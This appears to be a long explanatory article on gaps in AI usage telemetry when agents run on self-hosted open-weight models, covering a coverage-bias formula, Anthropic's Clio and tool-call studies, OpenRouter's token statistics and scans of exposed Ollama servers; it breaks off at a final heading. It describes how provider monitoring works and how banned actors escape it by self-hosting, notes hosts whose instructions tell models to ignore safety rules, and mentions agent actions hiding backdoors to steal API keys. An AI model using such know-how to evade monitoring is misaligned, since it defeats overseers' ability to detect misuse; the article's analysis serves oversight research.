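# What AI usage statistics miss when agents run on self-hosted open-weight models

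## Why a self-hosted agent does not appear in usage statistics

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, browsing the web or sending messages. Many agents depend on a model that a company, called a model provider, runs on its own computers and sells access to. The provider automatically keeps records of the requests it answers, called usage telemetry, and may publish totals from them without naming any customer.

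The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. An agent is self-hosted when its model runs on hardware owned or rented by its operator, the person or organisation that sets it to work. Its requests never reach a model provider, so they cannot appear in a provider's usage statistics. How well those statistics describe agents in general depends on how many agents are missing and what the missing ones do.

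### One task from instruction to result

Suppose a person tells an agent to compare the price of a certain pair of headphones on three shop websites and order from the cheapest.

The instruction goes first to the agent framework, the program around the model that stores the goal, calls the tools and feeds the results back. The framework adds a list of the available tools and sends everything to the inference server, the software that loads the model and answers requests to it. The model outputs text requesting the first shop's page. The framework opens the page with a browser tool, adds what it finds to the conversation and sends it all back to the inference server. Checking the other two shops takes two more rounds, and placing the order and reporting to the user take one each.

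Frameworks usually resend the whole conversation with each request, so the last request contains nearly everything: the instruction, the three pages, the prices and the choice. Whoever runs the inference server can therefore read the entire task. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) draws the same contrast between the company that runs an agent and serves it to users, which has access to all the agent's inputs and outputs, and the provider of a tool, which knows only the part that concerns its own service.

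The other observation points (places where agent activity leaves a record) hold much less:

- **The framework** can write a log, which stays on the operator's disk. Some makers also collect a signal of their own. Open Interpreter's *FAQ* describes one that tells the maker only that somebody sent a message.
- **The model** is a file of parameters and keeps no record.
- **The tools** may run on the operator's machine or on somebody else's. Raycast, which makes a desktop app with AI features, explains in *Local Models* that prompts to a local model stay on the user's machine, except when a tool such as image generation has to run on Raycast's servers.
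- **The network company** can see which addresses the agent contacts, when, and how much data passes, while encryption hides the content. Traffic patterns alone can give something away: the researchers behind *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) trained a classifier to recognise which agent a person was using. Their method needs traffic between the user and a remote agent. If both are on one computer, an eavesdropper has only the visits to the shops to work with.
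- **The shops**, as receiving services, each log a visit. None of them sees the comparison.
- **The payment company** records one purchase by one cardholder.

### Five ways to run the same agent

How the operator runs the model changes who can read the task, but the visits and the purchase look much the same to the shops and the payment company.

| Arrangement | Who runs the inference server | Who else can ordinarily read the task | In a provider's telemetry? |
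|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through its maker's API | The maker | The maker | Yes |
| Open-weight model hosted by a company | The hosting company | The hosting company | Yes |
| Open-weight model on rented processors | The operator | Nobody | No |
| The same model on the operator's own machine | The operator | Nobody | No |
| Framework on the operator's machine, model in the cloud | The model provider | The model provider | Yes |

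The maker of a closed model does not release its parameters, so every request in the headphone job goes to servers run by the maker or a partner. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service. All four count the tokens (word fragments) going into and out of each request and tie requests to an authenticated account. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps its standard logs for 90. OpenAI also offers an option under which it retains no data, so even an agent whose requests all pass through a provider may leave few records to study later. The paper bases its feasibility ratings on evidence from commercial providers and treats local deployment as a limit on the ratings' coverage.

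**A hosted open-weight model** gives the hosting company the same opportunity to log requests. If a different firm developed the model, that firm does not see the usage. Ollama, best known for an open-source inference server, also runs models in its own cloud, where it says it processes prompts and answers without storing them and keeps limited usage metadata. An open-weight model is therefore not necessarily self-hosted, since "open-weight" refers to how the developer released it, not who runs it. A provider may log every request and publish nothing, in which case the public knows no more about its customers' agents than about self-hosted ones. The provider could still release totals from its records, but nobody holds a central record of self-hosted agents.

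An operator can rent a machine from a cloud company, install an inference server such as vLLM and load the downloaded model. The cloud company knows its customer and the machine, but the prompts pass between the operator's own programs. According to vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection*, each installation reports its hardware and model type to the vLLM project by default, without identifying the user. The sample record lists two NVIDIA L4 processors in Google's cloud and the model's architecture. It doesn't include prompts or tasks, so an installation used to compare headphone prices and one used to write phishing messages could send identical records.

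When the model runs **on the operator's own machine**, no cloud company is involved either. NVIDIA publishes instructions for running OpenClaw, an agent framework, with a local model, and tells users that no data leaves the machine unless they add cloud or external integrations. By default, only programs on the same computer can reach Ollama's server. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2026), Ollama may still collect the app version, the number of requests and metadata about model downloads, but not the content of local prompts.

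*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that the platforms that distribute models record download counts, and that developers often ask for contact details first. Neither can substitute for usage figures, because neither shows what happens after the download. One download may lead to millions of runs or none, and people can share copies of the file.

Agents are often also called "local" when the framework runs on the operator's machine but the model runs in the cloud. Anthropic describes its coding agent Claude Code as running locally, and in the same passage explains that the program sends all prompts and model outputs over the network. The model provider sees such an agent's traffic as fully as any other customer's. Real Python's *Ollama* notes that Ollama can start Claude Code and similar agents with either a local or a cloud model, so the product name doesn't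 show where the model runs. Whether telemetry covers an agent depends on who runs its inference server.

### Counting agents without tracing them

The gap matters because some people would like aggregate telemetry to partly replace a more intrusive measure, which would give every agent an identifier, a credential that shows which agent it is or who is responsible for it. Identifiers allow attribution, which means tying an observed action to a particular agent or responsible person. Chan and colleagues see the value of this after an incident, but they also warn that once agents handle much of a person's life, information about the agents is close to information about the person, and governments or companies could use it for surveillance. Aggregate telemetry can show how many runs there were, of what kind, and how many a provider judged harmful, without revealing names to anyone outside the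 provider. However, it can inform policy only about the runs it covers, so a regulator who relies on it instead of identifiers will miss the rest.

The technology for counting privately exists. In ISRG's *Detecting Privacy Harms in Digital Identity using Divvi Up*, the proposal concerns digital identity wallets. Each wallet's report goes in pieces to several servers that do not collude, and the servers can compute the total without learning any single contribution. A regulator could then spot businesses that abuse the wallets without seeing what any one user did. For agents specifically, *Internet 3.0* (2025) proposes that they publish only aggregate statistics of their interactions, so that others can rank them by use and competence. (Those reports would carry the caller's identity and a digital signature, so they are not anonymous.)

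Operators of self-hosted agents could report their usage voluntarily. Mozilla.ai already offers a platform that collects usage events from people who run models on their own laptops, and presents it as a way to fill a gap in published figures. In *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, the company argues that an apparent decline in the use of small models may be misleading, because the data came from a service that passes requests to hosted models, and small models are the easiest to run at home. But operators decide whether to report. They can turn off vLLM's usage reports with a single setting, and those with something to hide have good reason to do so.

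In *AI SNITCHES*, the digital rights group Fight for the Future demands that large technology companies process data on the user's device by default. If they did, providers could inspect fewer people's agents, and their usage totals would cover a smaller share of what agents do.

### Coverage and the bias formula

Coverage is the share of all agent activity that could appear in a given source of statistics. If u is the unseen share, coverage is 1 − u, and the rate of anything one cares about, such as harmful runs, follows from

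true rate = (1 − u) × seen rate + u × unseen rate.

Subtracting the seen rate from both sides gives the error that comes from treating the published figure as the figure for everyone:

true rate − seen rate = u × (unseen rate − seen rate).

The error is small if the statistics miss few runs, or if the runs they miss resemble the ones they include. Providers cannot reduce this error by measuring their own customers more accurately.

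Suppose agents carry out 1,000,000 runs a day. Providers see 700,000 of them and recognise every harmful run among these, at a rate of 1 in 100,000, which makes 7. The other 300,000 runs are on self-hosted models, where 1 in 10,000 is harmful, which makes 30. Extending the providers' published rate to all runs would give an estimate of 10 harmful runs a day, but the actual total would be 37.

The published rate was correct for the runs behind it, but the analyst lacked u and the unseen rate, which provider data do not contain. With u still at 30%, the total would fall to 7 if the unseen rate were zero and rise to 307 if it were 1 in 1,000.

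Whether harm is more common in unseen use is open to argument. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect that it is. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and its developer cannot detect patterns of abuse or attribute misuse to anyone. Chan and colleagues add that a malicious actor might self-host to avoid detection. But people also run models locally to keep data private, work offline or save money, and Mozilla.ai thinks translation and summarising are probable uses of small local models. Tse and colleagues also note that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and skill to run, which concentrates the misuse risk from those models among well-resourced actors. The rate of harm in unseen use may well be higher, but these arguments do not establish how high it is.

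The value of u is also hard to estimate. Chan and colleagues supposed in 2024 that companies serving agents to users accounted for a substantial fraction of agent activity, both because the most capable models were available only through them and because they were convenient. The first reason has weakened. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that open-weight models increasingly have frontier capabilities. Convenience still favours the providers.

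### When users move out of view

Comparisons over time are also a problem because users can switch between hosted and self-hosted models. Suppose that in the invented example, providers ban some harmful customers, who then download a model and carry on, so that five of the seven harmful runs become self-hosted.

| | Runs a day | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | about 700,000 | 7 | 2 |
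| Unseen | about 300,000 | 30 | 35 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 37 | 37 |

The published rate falls by about 71%, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 350,000, although the number of harmful runs stays the same. Coverage hardly changes because only five runs in a million have moved, so even an analyst who knew u exactly would get no warning. The provider would have published the same figure if the banned customers had given up instead.

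Harmless users can also distort the trend. In March 2026 Anthropic was limiting some subscribers' access to its models from open agent platforms, and Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) explained how to move the same agents to a hosted open model or one on their own hardware. If 100,000 harmless runs in the example moved from the providers to home computers, the published rate would rise from 7 in 700,000 to 7 in 600,000, or by about 17%, even though the number of harmful runs had not changed.

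In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, a June 2025 comment on an OpenAI report about abuse of its models, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) predicted that threat actors would run their models locally within a year, "and we won't have this kind of visibility". A later case partly supports this prediction. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked in October 2025 for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports mentioned locally deployed models, including DeepSeek and Qwen.

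This case involved a person using a chat window, not an agent, and OpenAI could not see whether a local model had taken over the planning. The episode would look like a success for the safeguards in a count of requests, because the harmful plan was refused. OpenAI knew otherwise only because the user came back to have the report edited.

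## Two usage studies: Anthropic's tool calls and OpenRouter's token counts

Two published studies give a good idea of how much usage telemetry can reveal about the agents it covers. Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, studied what agents running on Claude were doing. It had the text of the requests, but only for its own models. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models run by other companies, studied which models people used and how much. Its researchers could compare models from dozens of companies, but they never saw a prompt.

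### How Clio groups conversations

A provider's logs contain people's private affairs, and far too much text for anyone to read. Anthropic's solution is Clio, a tool that has an AI model do the reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process that goes roughly like this:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short answer to a question, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
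2. Clio converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into groups, or clusters.
3. Clio discards every cluster that contains too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. A model reads sample conversations from each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
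5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still gives something private away.
6. Clio arranges the surviving clusters in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad topics down to thousands of narrow ones, for analysts to browse.

Suppose 400 people ask Claude to compare headphone prices. An analyst might see a cluster about comparing electronics prices, along with its size but no names. If three people ask for help with an unusual crime, their conversations may form a cluster too small to keep, or end up in a larger one with a vague title. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's summaries, gives a cluster with fewer than 50 chats as an example of one too small to keep.

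Clio sorts common topics well. When Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, it put 94% in the right broad category, against 5% for random guessing. They also found no private information in the final clusters from 5,000 real conversations. But they warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

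For its own safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. In one case, Clio grouped many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them. A provider can therefore learn things that its published totals leave out, but only by giving up some of its customers' anonymity.

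Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026 the company let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. The teams received categories and percentages but no conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026), a badly worded question could produce misleading categories, and these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. The teams first tested their questions on a public set of chats, but some that worked well there went wrong on real Claude traffic.

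### What Anthropic found in 998,481 tool calls

The results in the Clio paper came from people chatting with Claude and excluded business customers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the same privacy-preserving approach to study agents. Its basic unit is the tool call, a single request by a model to use a tool, for example to open a web page or run a command. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, through which thousands of customers run their own agents on Claude. Claude read each call and the conversation before it, then estimated the field of work, the risk of the action, how independently the agent was acting and whether a person was involved.

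The main results were:

- Nearly 50% of the calls were for software engineering. No other field made up more than a few percent.
- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a need for human approval.
- 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.
- 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

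The figures on human involvement are probably too high, and Anthropic treats them as upper bounds. Anthropic checked Claude's answers by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it said that no human was involved, but sometimes reported a human where there was none. This could happen with an agent that moderates users' messages, because it handles a lot of text written by people who are not supervising it. Involvement fell as the work became harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

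Claude scored actions from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy, and the researchers averaged the scores for each cluster of similar actions. One of the riskiest clusters, hiding backdoors in software to steal API keys (the credentials that programs use to access online services), averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. But Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests, and it could not tell whether the financial trades that agents ordered ever took place. A provider with the full text of a request may still be unable to tell a real attack from an exercise, so even the rate of harm among the agents it sees is uncertain. The invented example in the previous section left out this uncertainty by assuming that providers recognise every harmful run.

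As in the Clio paper, Anthropic left out clusters with too few calls or customers, and it notes that tasks only a few customers perform will not show up in the analysis. An unusual action may still count towards a percentage such as the 0.8%, but readers get no description of it.

The API sample also consists of separate actions, because Anthropic has no reliable way to join a customer's requests into a session. If the sample included the order from the headphone job, Claude could read the price checks that came before it, because the framework resends them, but the researchers would not know what the agent did afterwards. They might also miss a human review in the customer's own software.

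Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code. The median turn, the stretch Claude works before it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. These sessions are overwhelmingly about programming, so they provide little evidence about agents that shop or answer customers.

### Why long jobs dominate the figures

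Sampling individual calls gives more weight to agents that make many of them. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of coding agents that run on the software platform GitHub, contains 28,487,431 tool calls, an average of 45.6 for each session with a log. The headphone job needs only four calls, three to open the shops' pages and one to place the order. If an API handled equal numbers of both kinds of job, coding would account for half the jobs but about 92% of the tool calls. Anthropic's "nearly 50%" is a share of actions, so the share of agents that write software could be much lower.

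Counting tokens, as OpenRouter does, has a similar effect. Suppose the instruction and tool list for the headphone job come to 500 tokens, and each shop's page adds 10,000. If we ignore the model's short replies, the five requests contain 500, 10,500, 20,500, 30,500 and 30,500 tokens. The total is 92,500, about three times the length of the text itself, because the framework resends the earlier pages with each request. An agent that visits more shops resends those pages more times.

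### What OpenRouter records

OpenRouter forwards each customer's request to a company that runs the model the customer chose. By late 2025 it offered more than 300 closed and open-weight models from over 60 providers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed billions of OpenRouter requests, containing more than 100 trillion tokens. Most of the paper's figures cover November 2024 to November 2025.

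OpenRouter logs the time of each request, the model and provider, the number of tokens in and out, the speed of the response and whether the model called a tool. The researchers had these records but not the prompts or answers. For the final request in the headphone job, they would have seen the model's name and an input count of a little over 30,000 tokens, but no mention of headphones or shops.

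To estimate what people use the models for, OpenRouter sorts about 0.25% of prompts and answers by topic, but only for users who have agreed to share data in return for lower prices. It sends up to the first 1,000 characters of a prompt to a Google text classifier, which returns one or more topics with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The study ignored topics that scored below 0.5 and combined the others into broad categories such as programming, translation and roleplay.

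This protects privacy well, but the labels may be unrepresentative. The sample excludes users who refuse the discount, whose work may be more sensitive. The average prompt had also grown to more than 6,000 tokens, so the classifier receives only the beginning of many prompts. In an agent's prompt, the beginning may be standing instructions rather than the current task.

By late 2025, programming accounted for more than half of OpenRouter's tokens. This supports Anthropic's figure of nearly 50% less than it appears to, because both studies give extra weight to long jobs, and programming jobs are long. Aubakirova and colleagues found that requests involving code often had more than 20,000 tokens of input, far more than other requests.

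The researchers also estimated location, using the country in each account's billing details because they considered network addresses too imprecise. The United States had 47% of tokens and Singapore came second with 9%, ahead of Germany and China. Singapore's position may partly reflect where companies register their accounts, since a firm can pay from one country for staff in several others.

The study had no direct way to identify agents either. One of its proxies was the share of tokens from requests in which the model called a tool. That share rose through 2025, with a jump in May that came largely from one big account.

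### Open-weight models and the missing small ones

Open-weight models accounted for about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, so a good deal of open-weight use is hosted and can be counted.

However, the figure does not show how much more is self-hosted. Aubakirova and colleagues say in their limitations that their data exclude "locally hosted deployments", enterprise use and closed internal systems. Elsewhere they call OpenRouter a "representative lens" on large-scale use of language models, but it is hard to see how they could know this without data on the uses they exclude.

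The exclusion matters most for small models, which the study defines as having fewer than 15 billion parameters. Their share of open-weight tokens fell over the year, while medium and large models gained. The researchers concluded that users were moving to more capable models and that small models might no longer dominate open-weight use.

In *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, Mozilla.ai questions this decline because small models are the easiest to run at home. Their share on OpenRouter could fall because people stopped using them, moved them to their own machines, or brought new work to larger models. The following invented figures show how all three could produce the same statistic.

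| What happens | Small models, on OpenRouter | Larger open-weight models, on OpenRouter | Small models, on users' machines | Small models' reported share | All small-model use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 60 | 10 | 40% | 50 |
| Users switch to larger models | 25 | 75 | 10 | 25% | 35 |
| Users move small models to their own machines | 20 | 60 | 30 | 25% | 50 |
| Larger models attract new work | 40 | 120 | 10 | 25% | 50 |

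OpenRouter could check the last explanation by looking at small models' token counts instead of their share, since the counts would not have fallen if that explanation is right. It would have more trouble telling the first two apart, because small hosted models lose tokens in both cases, and larger models are gaining tokens anyway in a fast-growing market.

Aubakirova and colleagues give Mozilla.ai's argument some support when they say that many developers run open-weight models locally for coding to avoid API costs. But some small models on OpenRouter cost only about five US cents per million tokens, so most people would save very little by running them locally, though they might still do it for privacy or to work offline. Mozilla.ai offers no count of local use, and it is promoting a product that would help provide one. Its objection is a good reason not to assume that the decline extends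 to all use of small models, but it does not show that their total use held steady or grew.

### Depth against breadth

Anthropic's study has more depth, and OpenRouter's has more breadth.

| | Anthropic's API sample | Anthropic's Claude Code data | OpenRouter's 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main unit | Tool call | Turn or session | Token |
| Models | Claude | Claude | More than 300, closed and open-weight |
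| Information about the task | Claude's reading of the call and the conversation so far | Claude's reading of the session | A topic label for about 0.25% of prompts |
| Information about human oversight | An estimate from the text | Approvals and interruptions | None |
| Self-hosted agents | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Results from one study can't reliably fill the gaps in the other. Anthropic's results, for instance, don't justify assuming that 80% of agents on open-weight models also have safeguards, because use varies widely between models. On OpenRouter, programming and technology made up more than 80% of the use of Claude, while roleplay and casual chat often made up over two thirds of the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Roleplay accounted for about half of all open-weight tokens. If use differs this much between hosted models, there is little reason to assume that self-hosted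 agents behave like Claude's customers, so the seen rate in the bias formula is a poor guess at the unseen one.

The two datasets may also overlap. When an OpenRouter customer chooses Claude, the request can appear in Anthropic's logs too, so adding the totals would count it twice.

Researchers can avoid relying on a single model provider by studying tools instead. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked downloads of about 177,000 agent tools. Tools that change something, rather than only read it, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over 16 months. Self-hosted agents can use these tools as easily as other agents can, but researchers can't tell from a download whether a self-hosted agent used the tool.

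### Newer figures from 2026

EconoTimes' *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (2026) reports that OpenRouter published a new edition in December 2026, shortly after the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter. The new edition, *State of AI, 2026* (2026), covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens and 209 billion requests from December 2025 to November 2026. The token count is about 25 times that of the year before.

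The new edition has a better method for identifying agents. It scores each API key from 0 to 1 using seven signals, including the frequency of tool calls, the number of turns in a conversation and the time between requests. A key that scores at least 0.5 counts as agentic, one below 0.25 counts as human, and the rest are mixed. OpenRouter points out that the labels describe how a key behaves, not who is behind it. A person could be closely supervising an agentic key.

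By this measure, agents sent 79% of tokens in November 2026, up from 19% the previous December. They accounted for 54% of spending but only 21% of requests. These shares differ because agentic requests are larger, averaging 86,200 tokens in October, against about 3,500 for human requests. A newspaper could fairly report either that agents do most of the work on OpenRouter or that they make about a fifth of the requests, but the two reports would give readers very different impressions.

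The open-weight share of tokens also rose, from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026, though closed models still took nearly three quarters of the money. OpenRouter now counts far more open-weight use, but this may not be a larger share of all open-weight use, because better open-weight models also attract people who run them at home, and OpenRouter has no figures for those people. The company acknowledges that it "isn't the whole market".

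Vercel runs a similar routing service, used mainly by businesses, and publishes monthly figures. The July edition of its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open-weight models accounted for 29% of June's tokens, up from 11% in April. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the share had reached 56% by August. Vercel states that it counts only tokens routed through its own gateway, so its figures also leave out self-hosted models.

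Vercel's July figures are not directly comparable with OpenRouter's. Vercel's token share included only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, four Chinese labs that serve their own models, so a request to OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, for example, would not have counted. Vercel calls this method conservative. OpenRouter's 2025 study counted a model as open if its parameters were publicly available, whoever ran it.

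Nathan Lambert, who maintains a public dashboard of data on open models, calls all the available measurements of their adoption "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026). He thinks Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds probably handle a large amount of open-weight use, but he had not seen either company break down its usage by type of model. Some of the use missing from the public figures may therefore be in those companies' records.

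## Counting self-hosted models from outside: the scan of exposed Ollama servers

Usage studies depend on records held by a company. Security researchers can look for self-hosted models without such records by searching the internet for inference servers that respond to requests from anyone. In *Silent Brothers*, the security research group SentinelLABS describes a search it ran with Censys, a company that maps internet-connected devices. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 computers running Ollama.

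### How a scan finds an inference server

By default, Ollama listens for connections at address 127.0.0.1 on port 11434, a number the computer uses to direct messages to the right program. Every computer uses 127.0.0.1 to mean itself, so an agent framework on the same machine can reach the model but other machines can't. An owner who wants to use the model from a second computer can change the address to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama accept connections from the network. If the machine has a public address and no firewall blocks the port, anyone on the internet can then connect.

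Some owners may expose their servers without realising it. Ollama's own example for Docker, a tool that runs programs in isolated containers, opens the port to other machines, according to *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick. Docker also routes the traffic around ufw, a common Linux firewall.

A scanner tries one public address after another. An Ollama server replies to a simple web request with the words "Ollama is running", and it will list its models without asking for a password. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) used clues like these, along with port numbers and page titles, to recognise 15 tools. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports that over 25% of the Ollama servers it found were not on the default port, so a scan limited to that port would miss them.

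If the person with the headphone job had opened Ollama to the internet, a scanner could have recorded the computer's address and the model's name and size, but nothing about headphones. If Ollama had been left on its default setting, the scanner would not have found it.

### What 7.23 million observations represent

The SentinelLABS and Censys scan made 7.23 million observations in 130 countries, but a small group of computers accounted for most of them. The middle row and the averages below were calculated from the published figures.

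| Times observed | Hosts | Share of hosts | Share of observations | Average per host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | about 23,000 | 13% | nearly 76% | about 240 |
| 2 to 100 | about 89,000 | 51% | about 23% | about 19 |
| Once | about 63,000 | 36% | under 1% | 1 |

SentinelLABS writes that the 23,000 persistent hosts generate most of the "activity", but activity here means observations, and an observation records only that the scanner found the server online. A server that answered 10,000 prompts a day could have the same number of observations as one that answered none.

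The hosts that appeared once could be brief experiments, or machines whose owners noticed the open port and closed it. Some may be duplicates, because internet providers often change home customers' IP addresses, and a scan that identifies hosts by address would count the same computer again after each change.

A cumulative count grows quickly when hosts come and go. Suppose 20,000 servers stay online throughout, and each day 500 new ones appear for that day only. A scan on any single day finds 20,500 servers, but after 293 days the cumulative list has 20,000 + 293 × 500 = 166,500 entries.

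Censys found Ollama on 21,100 hosts on one day in September 2025. The longer SentinelLABS study averaged about 24,700 observations a day. If its scanner recorded each reachable host roughly once a day, about that many hosts were online at a time, which suggests that the two counts describe much the same population. This is only a rough check, because SentinelLABS doesn't state how often it recorded each host.

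Even 21,100 was probably too high. Over half of these hosts were in one of Amazon's networks, and more than 70% of those ran 49 or more network services, which is odd for a computer used to run a model. At Hetzner, a German hosting company, no host ran more than 26 services. Censys concluded that many of the Amazon machines were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. It removed every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600. SentinelLABS does not mention removing decoys from its count of 175,108.

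Censys then sent two short questions to the remaining servers, and about 1,500 answered at least one. Some of the others may have taken too long to respond.

### Why other counts range from 1,139 to 300,000

Other researchers have used different methods. Cisco's *Detecting exposed LLM servers* describes a tool that queries Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Insecurestack repeated Cisco's query seven months later in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*. Hou and colleagues used FOFA, a similar search engine. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) gives results from the security company's own scanner. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) is a warning about a flaw in Ollama that could leak data. KIberblick reports the newest count, by the security company Rapid7.

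| Source | Date | What it counted | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Entries in FOFA | 155,423 |
| Cisco | September 2025 | Results of a Shodan query | 1,139 |
| Censys | September 2025 | Hosts found on one day | 21,100 (10,600 without likely decoys) |
| SentinelLABS | Over 293 days | Every host found at least once | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Servers that required no password | 12,269 |
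| insecurestack | April 2026 | Results of the same Shodan query | Over 25,000 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | Not explained | About 300,000 |
| Rapid7, in KIberblick | 10 November 2026 | Open servers | 7,675 |

These figures can't be read as a trend. Better indexing by Shodan could account for nearly all of the 22-fold rise from 1,139, though insecurestack argues that it explains only some of it. Censys found 21,100 hosts in the same month that Cisco found 1,139, so Shodan had evidently missed most of them.

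Cyera's figure of 300,000 servers is the hardest to interpret. The advisory doesn't explain how they were counted, and it states that Ollama listens to the whole network by default, which contradicts SentinelLABS and KIberblick. The figure might be compatible with LeakIX's 12,269 if it is a total collected over many months, but the two would be very hard to reconcile if it counts servers online at one time.

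Rapid7's low figure doesn't prove a decline either. Censys (2026) announced in October that exposed AI infrastructure, a broader category, had grown by 63% in nine months. The country with the most hosts also differs between scans. China ranked first in the 293-day study, with about 30% of hosts according to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*. The United States ranked first in LeakIX's count and Germany in Rapid7's.

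Including other software raises the total but doesn't give a better count of self-hosted models. Hou and colleagues found 320,102 services across the 15 tools they scanned for, but these included chat interfaces that can send requests to a commercial provider and 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, which are programming environments. They found only 6,077 vLLM servers, about one for every 26 running Ollama. That ratio is a poor measure of use, because a single vLLM server is designed to handle a large volume of requests.

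An Ollama server may not run every model it lists. Rapid7 found that 79% of the 7,675 servers it studied listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. An agent using such a model is not self-hosted, even though its requests pass through a program on the owner's computer. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it couldn't tell which models people used.

The model lists may not reflect the owners' choices. Rapid7 found signs of access by strangers, such as models loaded from unfamiliar addresses, on 4,209 of the servers (54.8%). In 1,190 cases, the list included the name of a closed model such as GPT-4o, which someone had probably given to a small open-weight model.

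### What the scan found on the hosts

Over 48% of the hosts in the SentinelLABS study advertised support for tool calling. This label means only that a model can output a request for a tool. The scan did not look for an agent framework to carry out such requests, so the 48% would include a host whose owner only chats with a tool-capable model. SentinelLABS takes the figure as a sign that people had set the systems up to act, which is a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports.

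Many of the servers may have been idle. When insecurestack queried 254 hosts in the European Union, between 8% and 12% had a model loaded in memory. A loaded model may have been answering a person, an agent or a stranger who had come across the server, and the query doesn't show which.

At least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, had standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound because the scan could read only instructions that the server returned on request. The scan would also miss a model that someone had trained further to remove its safeguards. The figure doesn't measure how many agents were harmful, because an "uncensored" model may be writing fiction or phishing emails.

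The scan provides some evidence about small models, which Mozilla.ai suspected were missing from OpenRouter's data. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common on the exposed hosts, followed closely by smaller ones. In Censys' one-day count, about 87% of the running models took up less than 10 gigabytes. So people do host small models themselves, but a count of installed models can't show whether their use is growing.

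It was also hard to tell whose machines these were. When SentinelLABS sorted the hosts by type of network, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet companies. When it used broader categories, large cloud companies and telecom or residential networks each accounted for 32%. SentinelLABS considers both results accurate and attributes the difference to the difficulty of classifying networks. This uncertainty matters a lot because a regulator might respond quite differently to a problem in people's homes than to one in data centres.

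Another 16% of hosts had no label in the broader categories, and 19% had none for network type. SentinelLABS describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous, but the missing label means only that the researchers could not classify the network. Somebody else may know who runs it. Even a label would not identify the operator. It might lead to an internet or cloud company, which would then have to look up its customer.

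Scanning for agent frameworks comes closer to counting agents than scanning for Ollama servers does. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) announced daily scans for 15 frameworks that let AI models search for and break into vulnerable systems. Finding one shows that somebody has installed software for running an attacking agent, but it may not show where the model runs, since a framework can call a model on another computer.

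A more basic limitation of all these scans is that they never detect a correctly configured server. Researchers also can't estimate the number of hidden servers by multiplying the number of exposed ones by some factor, because the two groups probably differ. A bank has good reason to keep its models off the public internet, and so does a criminal hacker who doesn't want rivals or police to find them. The scans also count machines, whereas the unseen share and the unseen rate in the bias formula both refer to runs.

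### Download counts

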